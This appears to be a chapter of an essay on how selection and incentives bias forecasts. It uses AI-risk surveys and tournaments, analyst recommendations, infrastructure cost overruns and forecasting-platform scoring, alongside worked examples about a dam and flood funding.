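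The tournament lasted four months and had four stages. Hadshar (2023) explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants wrote down reasons for their forecasts and revised them in teams. FRI rewarded both accuracy and explanations that helped other people forecast better.

The two groups still disagreed at the end. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The table lists these estimates with Hadshar's dates for "advanced AI" and some results from the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports.

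| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | Open |
| Year by which advanced AI has an even chance | 2060 | 2046 | Open |
| Chance given to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did | 2.3% | 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Average chance given to four AI results that occurred, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four occurred |
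| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The gap on extinction may exist because pessimists are more likely to study catastrophic risks. Suppose that 1,000 people have the same information, and that 900 of them put the risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 10%. The people who see a 10% risk have a much stronger reason to work on it. If 20% of them do so, but only 1% of the others do, the field will contain 20 people who say 10% and 9 who say 1%. The median estimate in the field will be 10%, although the median among all 1,000 people is 1%.

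Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned their reputations mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates or to events unlike those in their record. On many short-range questions, predicting little change is accurate. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Selecting people who do well on such questions may favour those who are slow to expect upheaval.

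On the questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy overall. The experts did clearly better on the four AI results, each of which favours their forecasts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because the results largely reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models.

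As in AI, the experts expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, as would be expected if people choose fields in which they expect progress. This optimism made the experts' forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, so a reader who detects it still does not know which way to adjust the forecast.

The follow-up also does not settle the argument about extinction. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five gave a probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that AGI existed.

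Longterm Wiki reports that the two groups converged little over four months of exchanging reasons. On the date of advanced AI, the spread of estimates narrowed by 38% among superforecasters but widened by 35% among the AI experts, though with only nine experts, one or two people changing their minds could have moved the second figure a good deal. If the groups had disagreed only because they knew different things, the exchange should have brought them closer, so the disagreement seems to rest partly on starting assumptions that the arguments did not affect.

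As with the missile estimates, a reader should also check that both groups answered the same question. XPT superforecasters gave an even chance that advanced AI, defined as a system that could pass four specified tests, would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070.

### Finding the sampling frame

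A survey's sampling frame is the list of people who could have been asked. A report of what "experts believe" about the dam could be based on a frame of every engineer on a professional register, or of only the three firms that the owner usually hires.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts about AI risks, 269 of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Someone who had looked into the subject and found the risks negligible would probably not have stayed that long. Among the 227 who named a type of employer, only nine worked for a company developing the most advanced AI. The panel is well suited to the study's purpose of comparing AI risks with one another, but its makeup makes it a poor guide to how worried AI researchers are in general.

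The views in a set of published interviews depend on who was invited, who agreed and which interviews were published. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams were over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews but published only 12 by then, and it acknowledged that the sample was not representative. The interviews are good evidence that some people inside these companies are very worried, but they cannot show how many.

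A frame can also affect what counts as a correct answer. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average answer was 23%. FRI's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress itself. FRI corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the problem, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Who sits on the panel affects both the forecast, which members make now, and the result, which the panel's opinions will decide in 2030.

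### Checking who replied

The AI Impacts surveys are sent to an unusually well-defined group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, for which the researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of working addresses. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

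Researchers who were frightened of AI may have been more likely to reply. To limit this bias, the organisers sent an invitation that mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and they offered $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit when the questions turned to extinction.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey but concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part. Only 10.3% of respondents, however, said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. More tellingly, the median among people who had thought about those effects only "a little" or "very little" was also 5%. AI Impacts has a stake in its survey's reputation, but anyone with the responses can repeat this comparison.

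Grace and colleagues also found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures. Both findings can be true, because a group of very worried people can raise the mean without moving the median. In 2023 the mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median. If worried researchers did reply more often, the bias would affect the mean much more than the median.

People may also have refused to respond because they thought the subject foolish. AI Impacts cites a very small informal poll suggesting that such objections might account for 10% of non-respondents, or about 8.5% of everyone contacted. On a related question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If all the objectors would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did, that share would fall to about 53% and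 the median would still be at least 5%. A boycott of this size would therefore make little difference, as AI Impacts says, but so small a poll is weak evidence of how many people objected.

Other differences in response rates pushed the results in different directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who had taken their first degrees in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction, so more replies from them would have made the survey's results more alarming. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

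The newest edition warrants more caution. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median risk estimate doubled to 10% between the two editions, but the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so some of the increase could reflect a change in who replied.

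The fall in response also leaves more room for bias in any single figure. In the newest edition, 51% of those who answered the extinction questions put the risk at 10% or more. If people with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up only about 34% of the researchers invited, and if they were three times as likely, about 26%. In either case, "half of AI researchers" would be an exaggeration, but "a quarter or more" would still be correct. Calculating how uneven the response must be to overturn a conclusion is usually more helpful than calling a response rate good or bad.

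AI Impacts says that its survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew names. A perfect response rate would not have fixed this. These researchers may know things that academics do not. Portfolio notes that the heads of such companies expect far more progress than LEAP's median expert, though they also have far more to gain from being believed. The AI Impacts answers were also about 21 months old when published, a long time in this field.

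### Asking what people believed before they joined

The AI Impacts argument about optimism depends on what researchers believed before they entered the field, which neither MIRI's collection nor the surveys recorded. The most direct test would be to ask students for a forecast before they choose a specialism and again several years later. If those who went into AGI research had already expected AGI two decades sooner than their classmates did, selection would explain the gap. Knowledge or the influence of colleagues would explain it if the two groups' forecasts were similar at first and the future researchers' forecasts changed after they learned more.

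Such a study should also follow people who leave the field. A researcher who concludes that AI risk is small may move to another subject and drop out of later surveys, which can raise the average level of concern even if no one who stays changes their mind.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event about AI risk. Before the event began, the median answer for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was already in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Someone who polled the audience only afterward might have concluded that the speakers had caused the alarm. The study attributes the gap between the audience and the researchers partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

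If nobody asked forecasters for their views in advance, their old writings can sometimes show what they thought. If the engineer who now gives the dam a 2% chance of failure wrote in his student thesis that people worry too much about old earth dams, he held that opinion before he inspected this one. The ministry can ask him which of the seepage readings, if any, would have changed his mind.

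## Estimating how far a stake bends the stated forecast

Even a fairly chosen forecaster may want the listener to believe a particular figure. If this stake raises the stated figure, the listener can correct it by subtracting the excess, but only if they know how large the excess is and the forecaster does not respond by exaggerating more.

### When talk costs nothing

Suppose the council's engineer has worked out what share of the town would flood if the dam burst. The ministry's official does not know the answer and thinks every value from 0 (none of the town) to 1 (all of it) is equally likely. She will pay for flood defences to match her estimate, so she wants it to be right. The council wants her estimate to be 0.05 above the truth, which would bring in slightly more money than the defences need, and the engineer wants the same. Economists call his statements cheap talk because he loses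 nothing by making them and the official cannot check them at the time.

An engineer who had found a share of 0.40 would say 0.45 if the official believed whatever he said. If she knew what he wanted and subtracted 0.05, he would say 0.50. If she then subtracted 0.10, he would say 0.55. Whatever rule she uses to adjust his number, he can choose a number that leads her to 0.05 above the truth, so she cannot rely on any exact figure he gives.

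Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information a speaker can convey when their interests differ from the listener's. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth.

Take two ranges, "low" and "high", that meet at a cut point c. After hearing "low" the official settles on the middle of the low range, c/2, and after hearing "high" she settles on (1 + c)/2. An engineer who has found a share of exactly c wants her to settle on c + 0.05. He must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise engineers with values just to one side of the cut would gain by sending the wrong one. So c + 0.05 has to lie halfway between the official's two figures:

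c + 0.05 = 1/4 + c/2, which gives c = 0.4.

The high range is therefore wider than the low one, which keeps the engineer honest. If he has found 0.35, he would like the official to settle on 0.40. Saying "high" would lead her to settle on 0.70, while saying "low" would lead her to 0.20, which is closer to what he wants.

With more ranges, the same condition must hold at every cut point, so each range is longer than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want, here 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Three ranges then have lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so L is about 0.13.

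| Message | True share of the town flooded | Figure the official settles on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A fourth range does not fit, because the extra lengths alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) add up to 1.2. If the council wanted a figure 0.25 too high, even a second range would not fit, because it would have to be 1 longer than the first. The engineer could then convey nothing, and the official would stay at 0.5, even though both sides agree that a bigger flood calls for more money.

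There is always another equilibrium in which the engineer says nothing useful and the official ignores him. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they had to choose before the engineer did his work, and that the official does better as their interests get closer. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the result.

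An official who understands the council's wish makes estimates that are right on average. Within each range she is too high as often as she is too low, but she loses detail. Her typical error (the square root of her average squared error) is about 0.13, compared with 0.29 if she had heard nothing and zero if the engineer had told her the truth.

A naive official who takes the engineer's number at face value will be about 0.05 too high almost every time. When the gap is this small, her individual errors are smaller than the wary official's, so suspicion can do more harm than credulity. But she has no protection if the gap turns out to be much larger. A ministry that took such numbers at face value when funding defences for hundreds of towns would also overspend on nearly all of them, whereas the wary official's errors would tend to cancel out.

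The model assumes that the council wants only a little more money than the truth justifies. If the council wanted as much as possible however small the flood, the engineer would always send whichever message brought in the most money, and the official would learn nothing from it.

### When the forecaster also wants to be right

Exaggerating has some downside for many forecasters, because people later compare their figures with what happened. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, model forecasters who want to appear well informed and to be more accurate than their rivals. The paper then adds a partisan incentive by assuming that the audience rewards forecasters who lean in one direction.

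Each forecaster combines public information, which everyone has, with private information of their own. In the model's solution, the average bias is proportional to

β × τ ÷ (τ + ν),

where β measures how much optimism the audience rewards, τ is the precision of the forecaster's private information and ν is the precision of the public information. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it is high when errors are small.) The bias therefore grows with the reward for it and with the forecaster's own precision, and it shrinks as public information improves.

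If private and public information are equally precise, the fraction τ ÷ (τ + ν) is 1/2. If the forecaster's information is three times as precise as the public's, the fraction rises to 3/4 and the bias is 50% larger. If the public's information is nine times as precise as the forecaster's, the fraction falls to 1/10. At the dam, the forecast of the owner's engineer would be most biased when only he has seen the seepage readings, and much less biased once the owner publishes them.

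Because accuracy counts in this model, a forecaster whose private information supports a higher forecast still gives a higher one. A listener can therefore work back from the forecast to what the forecaster knew, which the ministry's official could not do with the council's engineer. To do so, the listener must know how the forecaster is rewarded.

The prediction that better-informed forecasters are more biased is open to doubt. Marinovic and colleagues cite Fang and Yasuda, who found that a good personal reputation restrains conflicts of interest among share analysts. This suggests that the best-informed analysts may be less biased than others. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who used mergers between brokerage firms to study the effect of having fewer competing analysts. Bias tended to be lower where competition was stronger, which is consistent with the model.

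### Share analysts and their employers' clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the lead underwriter organises the sale for a fee. The bank often also employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. A favourable recommendation pleases the client and may win the bank more business. But the underwriter has also examined the company closely, so its analysts may know more than others.

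Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested these two possibilities against each other. They took 391 American companies that went public in 1990 or 1991 and collected 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts made within a year of the offerings. Analysts at the lead underwriter made 112 of them, and analysts at other firms made 102. The table shows each group's average return minus the return on companies of similar size.

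| Period | Recommended by the underwriter | Recommended by others |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' recommendations did worse by about 18 percentage points over the year, or 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack allowed for company size, timing and industry. If the underwriters had known more, their recommendations should have done better. Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice a little, since prices rose less when it came out, although that difference could have been due to chance. If they had discounted it enough, the two groups of recommendations would have performed about equally well afterwards.

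Less skilled analysts at the underwriting banks could have produced the same result, so Michaely and Womack also compared each bank's "buy" recommendations for its own clients with those it made for other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14 banks they examined, the shares of the bank's own clients did worse after the recommendation. If being a client made no difference, at least 12 of 14 banks would show this pattern less than 1% of the time.

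This is good evidence of bias, but it does not prove shading, because nobody compared what the analysts wrote with what they privately believed. A company is likely to choose the bank that values it most highly, so an honest analyst at the winning bank will tend to be too enthusiastic. Analysts may also sincerely believe that their own clients are special. Michaely and Womack asked 31 investment professionals whether the bias arose because companies chose enthusiastic banks or because analysts deliberately favoured clients. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose deliberate favour, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had an interest in giving the other answer. Still, the respondents were giving opinions about a summary of the results, and they may have read newspaper stories about crooked analysts.

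The comparison may also understate the bias. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, point out that a bank may want future business from companies that are not yet clients. If so, the "other" analysts shared some of that interest. Only three of the 360 recommendations that Michaely and Womack found were "sell", and none of those came from an underwriter. Investors who know that analysts avoid giving bad news can partly allow for it by reading "hold" as a warning.

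Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied how the earnings forecasts of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000 related to the analysts' careers. They had no data on pay, so they looked at who moved to a more or less prestigious firm. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among analysts of similar accuracy, those who often forecast higher earnings than their colleagues did were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

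Job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism for analysts who covered companies their own firm had underwritten. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than in earlier years, and slightly weaker evidence suggests that optimism mattered more.

These results show that the industry rewarded optimistic forecasts, but not how many analysts changed their forecasts to earn the reward. Firms that promote sincere optimists would produce the same pattern, and investors would get optimistic advice either way.

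Later research found that the same stake can bias an analyst's forecasts upward at one time and downward at another. *Career concerns of banking analysts* examined forecasts of the earnings of banks that might one day hire the analyst. The first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for such banks, but the last was relatively pessimistic, presumably because a low final forecast is easy for the bank to beat. The same analysts showed no such pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them. An investigator who assumed that these analysts always favored high forecasts would therefore have misjudged the direction of the bias late in the year.

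The pattern grew stronger after the Global Settlement, a 2003 agreement in which American regulators required large investment banks to separate their research from their banking business. Ke and Yu (2006) also found biased forecasts at brokerage firms with no investment-banking business. They concluded that analysts were trying to please company managers to get better information from them. Removing one interest may leave others in place or make them more important.

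### Cost estimates for large projects

The promoters of a railway or bridge want approval, and a low cost estimate helps them get it. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects with the estimates available at the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

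Flyvbjerg and colleagues then tested possible causes by the pattern of errors each would produce. If estimators had poor data or bad luck, they should have overestimated about as often as they underestimated, and their estimates should have improved as techniques did. The researchers found neither. If estimators were sincerely too optimistic, the profession should have learned from its mistakes, but overruns were about as large at the end of the 70 years studied as at the beginning. The researchers concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, which they called lying and which we call shading here.

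The case against honest technical error as the explanation is fairly strong, but the case against sincere optimism is much weaker. Flyvbjerg and colleagues noted that promoters face little penalty for optimistic estimates. Promoters have little reason to examine their own optimism as a result, and weak penalties could preserve sincere errors as well as dishonest ones. The evidence on whether forecasts improved over time is also thinner than the total number of projects suggests, because the researchers knew the date of the decision to build for only 111 projects. They found no trend in these, but that doesn't quite show that there was none.

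Selection could produce overruns even without lies or optimism. Suppose 300 proposed projects would each cost £100 million. Honest estimators put 100 of them at £80 million, 100 at £100 million and 100 at £120 million, so their errors cancel out. The government builds the 200 that look cheapest. Half of these overrun by 25% and the other half match their estimates. The average overrun is 12.5%, and no project comes in under its estimate, because the government didn't build the ones with high estimates. Better techniques should have narrowed the errors and reduced this effect over time, so the lack of improvement counts somewhat against selection too.

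Interviews give more direct evidence of intent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite Martin Wachs, who interviewed officials, consultants and planners involved in American public transport. Many told him that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner said he had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its expected passenger numbers to please an elected official. Such admissions are more persuasive than denials because they can harm the speaker if people believe them. But Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes similar interviews in Britain. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that forecasters did not name optimism as a main cause when researchers asked why their forecasts had been inaccurate, but it concedes that people may be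 unaware of their own optimism.

Flyvbjerg's later work explains the bias differently. His *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) treats both optimism and misrepresentation as root causes, and says misrepresentation matters more where political pressure is high. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that optimism causes most of the bias in small projects that senior managers ignore, and that politics causes most of it in big ones. These claims still need testing, but the difference between road and rail projects offers some support. American states receive most of their road money by formula, whereas rail projects often must win a vote or compete for a grant. However, rail projects may also be technically harder to estimate.

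Critics reject the idea that an overrun must come from either an error or a lie, because large projects change as people design and build them. They also dispute how to measure an overrun. *Make or Break* notes that the result depends on which points in a project's life the researcher compares. If a project has an estimate of £100 million when the government approves it, a contract price of £120 million and a final cost of £126 million, the overrun is 26% from approval but only 5% from the contract. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on artefacts of method.

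Flyvbjerg and colleagues had already defended their starting point in 2002, arguing that the estimate available when a project is approved is the one whose accuracy matters, because the decision relies on it. They added that promoters sometimes leave out predictable safety or environmental costs to get a project started, and that a later "change" to add them is then part of the deception. In *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018) accused the critics of mixing inconsistent starting points and using unreliable data. According to a further reply, *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era* (2019), the critics had quietly corrected one of 14 alleged statistical errors and ignored the other 13.

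Flyvbjerg has the stronger argument about where to start measuring, at least for someone deciding whether to approve a project. But the choice of starting point affects only the size of the overrun. Whether the overrun is 5% or 26%, it could come from shading, optimism, selection or a change of design.

An official who only wants a better estimate may not need to know the cause of the bias. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate using the outcomes of similar finished projects, and its first use in project management, for a tram line in Edinburgh. If the dam's owner puts repairs at £10 million and similar repairs have overrun by 28% on average, the ministry should budget £12.8 million. The cause matters again once people expect the correction. A sincere optimist will still say £10 million, but an owner who is shading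 the estimate can say £7.8 million, and the ministry's correction will bring it back to £10 million.

### One-off catastrophes

The average analyst in Hong and Kubik's data followed about nine companies. Companies publish earnings every quarter, so an analyst who forecast every result could be checked about 36 times a year. Suppose the standard deviation of her errors is four times her bias. After 64 independent results, the bias would be twice its standard error. An attentive investor could therefore notice it in less than two years, whereas the dam might provide one result in a century.

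A steady bias also does fairly little harm when results are frequent, because people can learn to correct for it. Investors can more easily correct the forecasts of an analyst who is always 3 cents too low than those of an analyst who is sometimes 2 cents too high and sometimes 2 cents too low. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* reports that analysts with consistent errors are less likely to lose status, and that some deliberately forecast low to make their errors more consistent. People can't learn such a correction for forecasts of a single catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, because there are no past errors to learn from.

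The sizes of these biases therefore cannot be applied to forecasts of catastrophe. The ministry cannot use an 18-point gap between share returns or a 28% overrun on a railway to work out whether the owner's 2% should be 3% or 10%. It also cannot assume that forecasts of catastrophe are more biased because feedback is rarer. The reward for biasing them might be smaller, and a forecaster who would die in the disaster has a reason to get the answer right. But the analysts' record does show that bias can last for years even when results arrive every quarter and investors have money at stake.

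The reasoning about cheap talk applies better, provided the listener has some idea of what the speaker wants. Decisions about catastrophes are often between acting and not acting, and a warning from someone with a stake can still help with such a choice. Suppose the chance that the dam will fail could be anything from 0 to 20%, with every value equally likely. The ministry thinks repairs are worthwhile if the chance is above 5%, but the council's engineer wants them if it is above 2%. He will say "repair" for any value over 2%, and the average chance in those cases is 11%. The ministry should therefore follow his advice, even though it will sometimes pay for repairs it would not have chosen. When he says "don't repair", the average chance is 1%, so the ministry can save the money. If the ministry's threshold were 12%, his warning alone would never justify repairs.

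An exact figure from the same engineer, such as 14%, would deserve no more weight than the word "repair" unless he could show how he reached it.

The ministry can also use the method that Michaely and Womack applied to the 14 banks, without waiting for a disaster. It can ask the owner's engineer to assess several dams, including some that belong to other owners, and give the same files to engineers with no connection to any of the owners. If he agrees with them about the other dams but rates his employer's dam as much safer than they do, the difference is a rough measure of how far his position bends his forecast. He may know something about that dam that is not in the file, so the ministry should ask him about this before treating the whole difference as bias.

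## Checking what forecasters are rewarded for

Even an engineer who does not care what the ministry believes about the dam may misstate his estimate because he wants to seem good at his job. Clients, newspapers and prize committees reward forecasters who seem accurate, and forecasters can often earn more credit by giving a forecast they do not believe.

### Reputations and prizes

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, but one forecaster's own research points to 6%. She trusts the two estimates equally, so her honest forecast is 4%, halfway between them.

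Suppose the public expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's research suggests 6%, and she gives the two equal weight, so she expects 4%. Her clients want to know how good her research is. If she forecasts 4% and they assume she is honest, they can work out that her research suggested 6%, and next year they will compare that 6% with actual growth. Since she expects growth of 4%, she expects her research to look two points out. It would look better if her clients thought it had suggested 4%, so she has a reason to forecast 3%, which is what an honest forecaster would say if her research suggested 4%. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that a forecaster has this reason to move towards the public expectation whenever she wants a reputation for good information and her clients assume she is honest.

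A prize for the single most accurate forecast instead pushes her forecast away from the public expectation of 2%. Growth of 4% is the most likely outcome, but a slightly higher figure is almost as likely to be right. Her rivals' forecasts also lean towards 2%, so the further growth ends up from 2%, the fewer of them will have forecast it. If she forecasts slightly above 4% and wins, she can therefore expect to share the prize with fewer people. In a contest with a very large number of entrants who all reason this way, she forecasts about 4.5%.

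The size of these shifts depends on how precise her research is (τ) compared with public information (ν). Ottaviani and Sørensen give the weight that she puts on her own research in each case:

- if she is honest, τ ÷ (τ + ν);
- if she seeks a reputation and her clients take her at her word, the square of that fraction;
- in a contest, (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) ÷ 2ν.

| Precision of her research | Honest forecast | Seeking a reputation | In a contest |
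|---|---|---|---|
| One-third that of public information | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| The same | 4.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Three times as high | 5.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

Experienced clients will not take her at her word. As with the council's engineer in the cheap-talk example, any correction they make gives her a reason to shade her forecast further, so there is no equilibrium in which she reveals exactly what she knows. In the simplest informative equilibrium, she can say only whether her research points above or below 2%. If growth typically differs from the public expectation by two percentage points, and her research is typically off by the same amount, her clients expect 3.1% growth after "above" and 0.9% after "below". They are right on average, but they cannot tell research that points to 6% from research that points to 2.5%. An investigator who tests her forecasts for herding will find none,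 even though her wish for a good reputation has kept much of what she knows from her clients.

These results assume that a forecaster does not know how good she is. The honest forecasts of well-informed people are further from the public expectation, so a forecaster who knows she is good has a reason to exaggerate that difference to show it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Lamont's finding that older forecasters depart further from the consensus. This may be because older forecasters have less need to protect a reputation, but it may also be because they have learned how good they are.

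Forecasters' errors can show whether the pressure to exaggerate or the pressure to herd is stronger. If a forecaster is honest, nobody can predict her errors from her forecasts. If she exaggerates, her forecasts above the public expectation will usually be too high. If she herds, shading her forecasts towards that expectation, those above it will usually be too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues that found strong signs of exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues call the evidence on share analysts mixed, because Jegadeesh and Kim found signs of herding in analysts' recommendations. Marinovic and colleagues also show that the two pressures can cancel out, but only at one exact balance between them.

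Neither pattern proves that anyone misreported a belief. A forecaster who sincerely overrates her own research will also exaggerate, and one who underrates it will also stay too close to the consensus. Honest forecasts always vary less than outcomes because they cannot include surprises, so low variation alone is not evidence of herding. For example, the growth forecasts that the magazine Business Week collected each year from 1972 to 2004 varied less than growth itself.

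Investigators can sometimes compare forecasts that people make under their own names with anonymous ones. Economists have run anonymous surveys since 1946, partly in the hope of getting more honest answers. For a single event such as the failure of the dam, there may be no past errors or anonymous survey to check, so the ministry has to look at how the engineers are rewarded. If engineers lose contracts by looking foolish, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If engineers become famous only by being right when everyone else is wrong, the ministry should be more careful about a bold figure.

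### Points and rankings on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms are websites where people predict the answers to public questions for points, rankings and sometimes money. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined three of them: Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. The platforms' rules may have changed since, but the problems can arise wherever similar rules apply.

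Prizes for the top few places reward luck as well as accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true probability distribution for every answer and competed against 30 less accurate players. If this perfect forecaster reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. She could raise this to 16.2% by distorting her forecast on one question and to 17.3% by distorting two. Some of that gain may be noise, since these were the best results from the many distortions the researchers tried. Once a tournament had about ten questions, distorting a single one helped much less. But in another simulation with 30 questions and 100 players, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while players whose forecasts were slightly off did so about 15% of the time, because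 their errors made their scores vary more and so made a lucky high score more likely.

The title of superforecaster can create a similar temptation. Good Judgment chose new superforecasters from the top 2% of people on its open platform, and finishing in the top 2% is a slightly different goal from being as accurate as possible.

An average score also rewards people for avoiding hard questions. Someone who knows that an event has a 50% chance, and says so, gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. If her average so far is 0.16, answering will make it worse, even though nobody could give a better answer. With that average, she should expect to worsen her score by answering any question where the true chance is between 20% and 80%. Two forecasters' averages are therefore comparable only if they answered much the same questions.

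If a platform instead adds up points over many questions, people gain by answering as many as possible, and the easiest way is to copy the crowd. One of the paper's two authors, who was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community's median forecast on every question without thinking. Copying can make a crowd look more certain than it is and slow its reaction to news. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters copied a figure of 10% and never updated it, while the other 40 moved to 30% because of new evidence. The average is then only 18%, and the median is still 10%.

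Forecasters who compete also have a reason to keep evidence to themselves. Eight of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One leading forecaster said that he commented less than he used to, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because he did not benefit from sharing. Others may have disliked writing comments, so these figures alone do not show how much evidence people held back.

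### Judging forecasts only after a disaster

People reward exaggeration, even without running a contest, when they ignore forecasts until something terrible happens and then look for those who predicted it. Lerch and colleagues list newspaper headlines from after the 2008 financial crisis, including "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". Tichy (2023) points out in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* that someone who predicts a crisis every year loses little in the good years, when nobody checks, and gets television interviews and book sales when a crisis comes.

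The simulation by Lerch and colleagues, in which an "extremist" beat the best possible forecaster on the most extreme cases, shows why this happens. Each outcome was the sum of a foreseeable part and an unforeseeable part that accounted for two-thirds of the variance. Outcomes averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The best forecaster reported the foreseeable part, the extremist added 2.5 to it, and a third forecaster always predicted zero. The average forecasts below follow from this set-up, and the errors come from the simulation.

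| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Average forecast in the top 5% of cases | Mean squared error, top 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 0.7 | 2.12 |
| Always says zero | 0.99 | 0 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 3.2 | 1.61 |

Over all cases, the extremist's constant bias adds about 2.5² = 6.25 to the squared error. But in the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the average outcome was about 2.1. Most of these outcomes were raised by something unforeseeable, so the best forecaster's predictions were too low by about 1.4 on average, while the extremist's were too high by only about 1.1.

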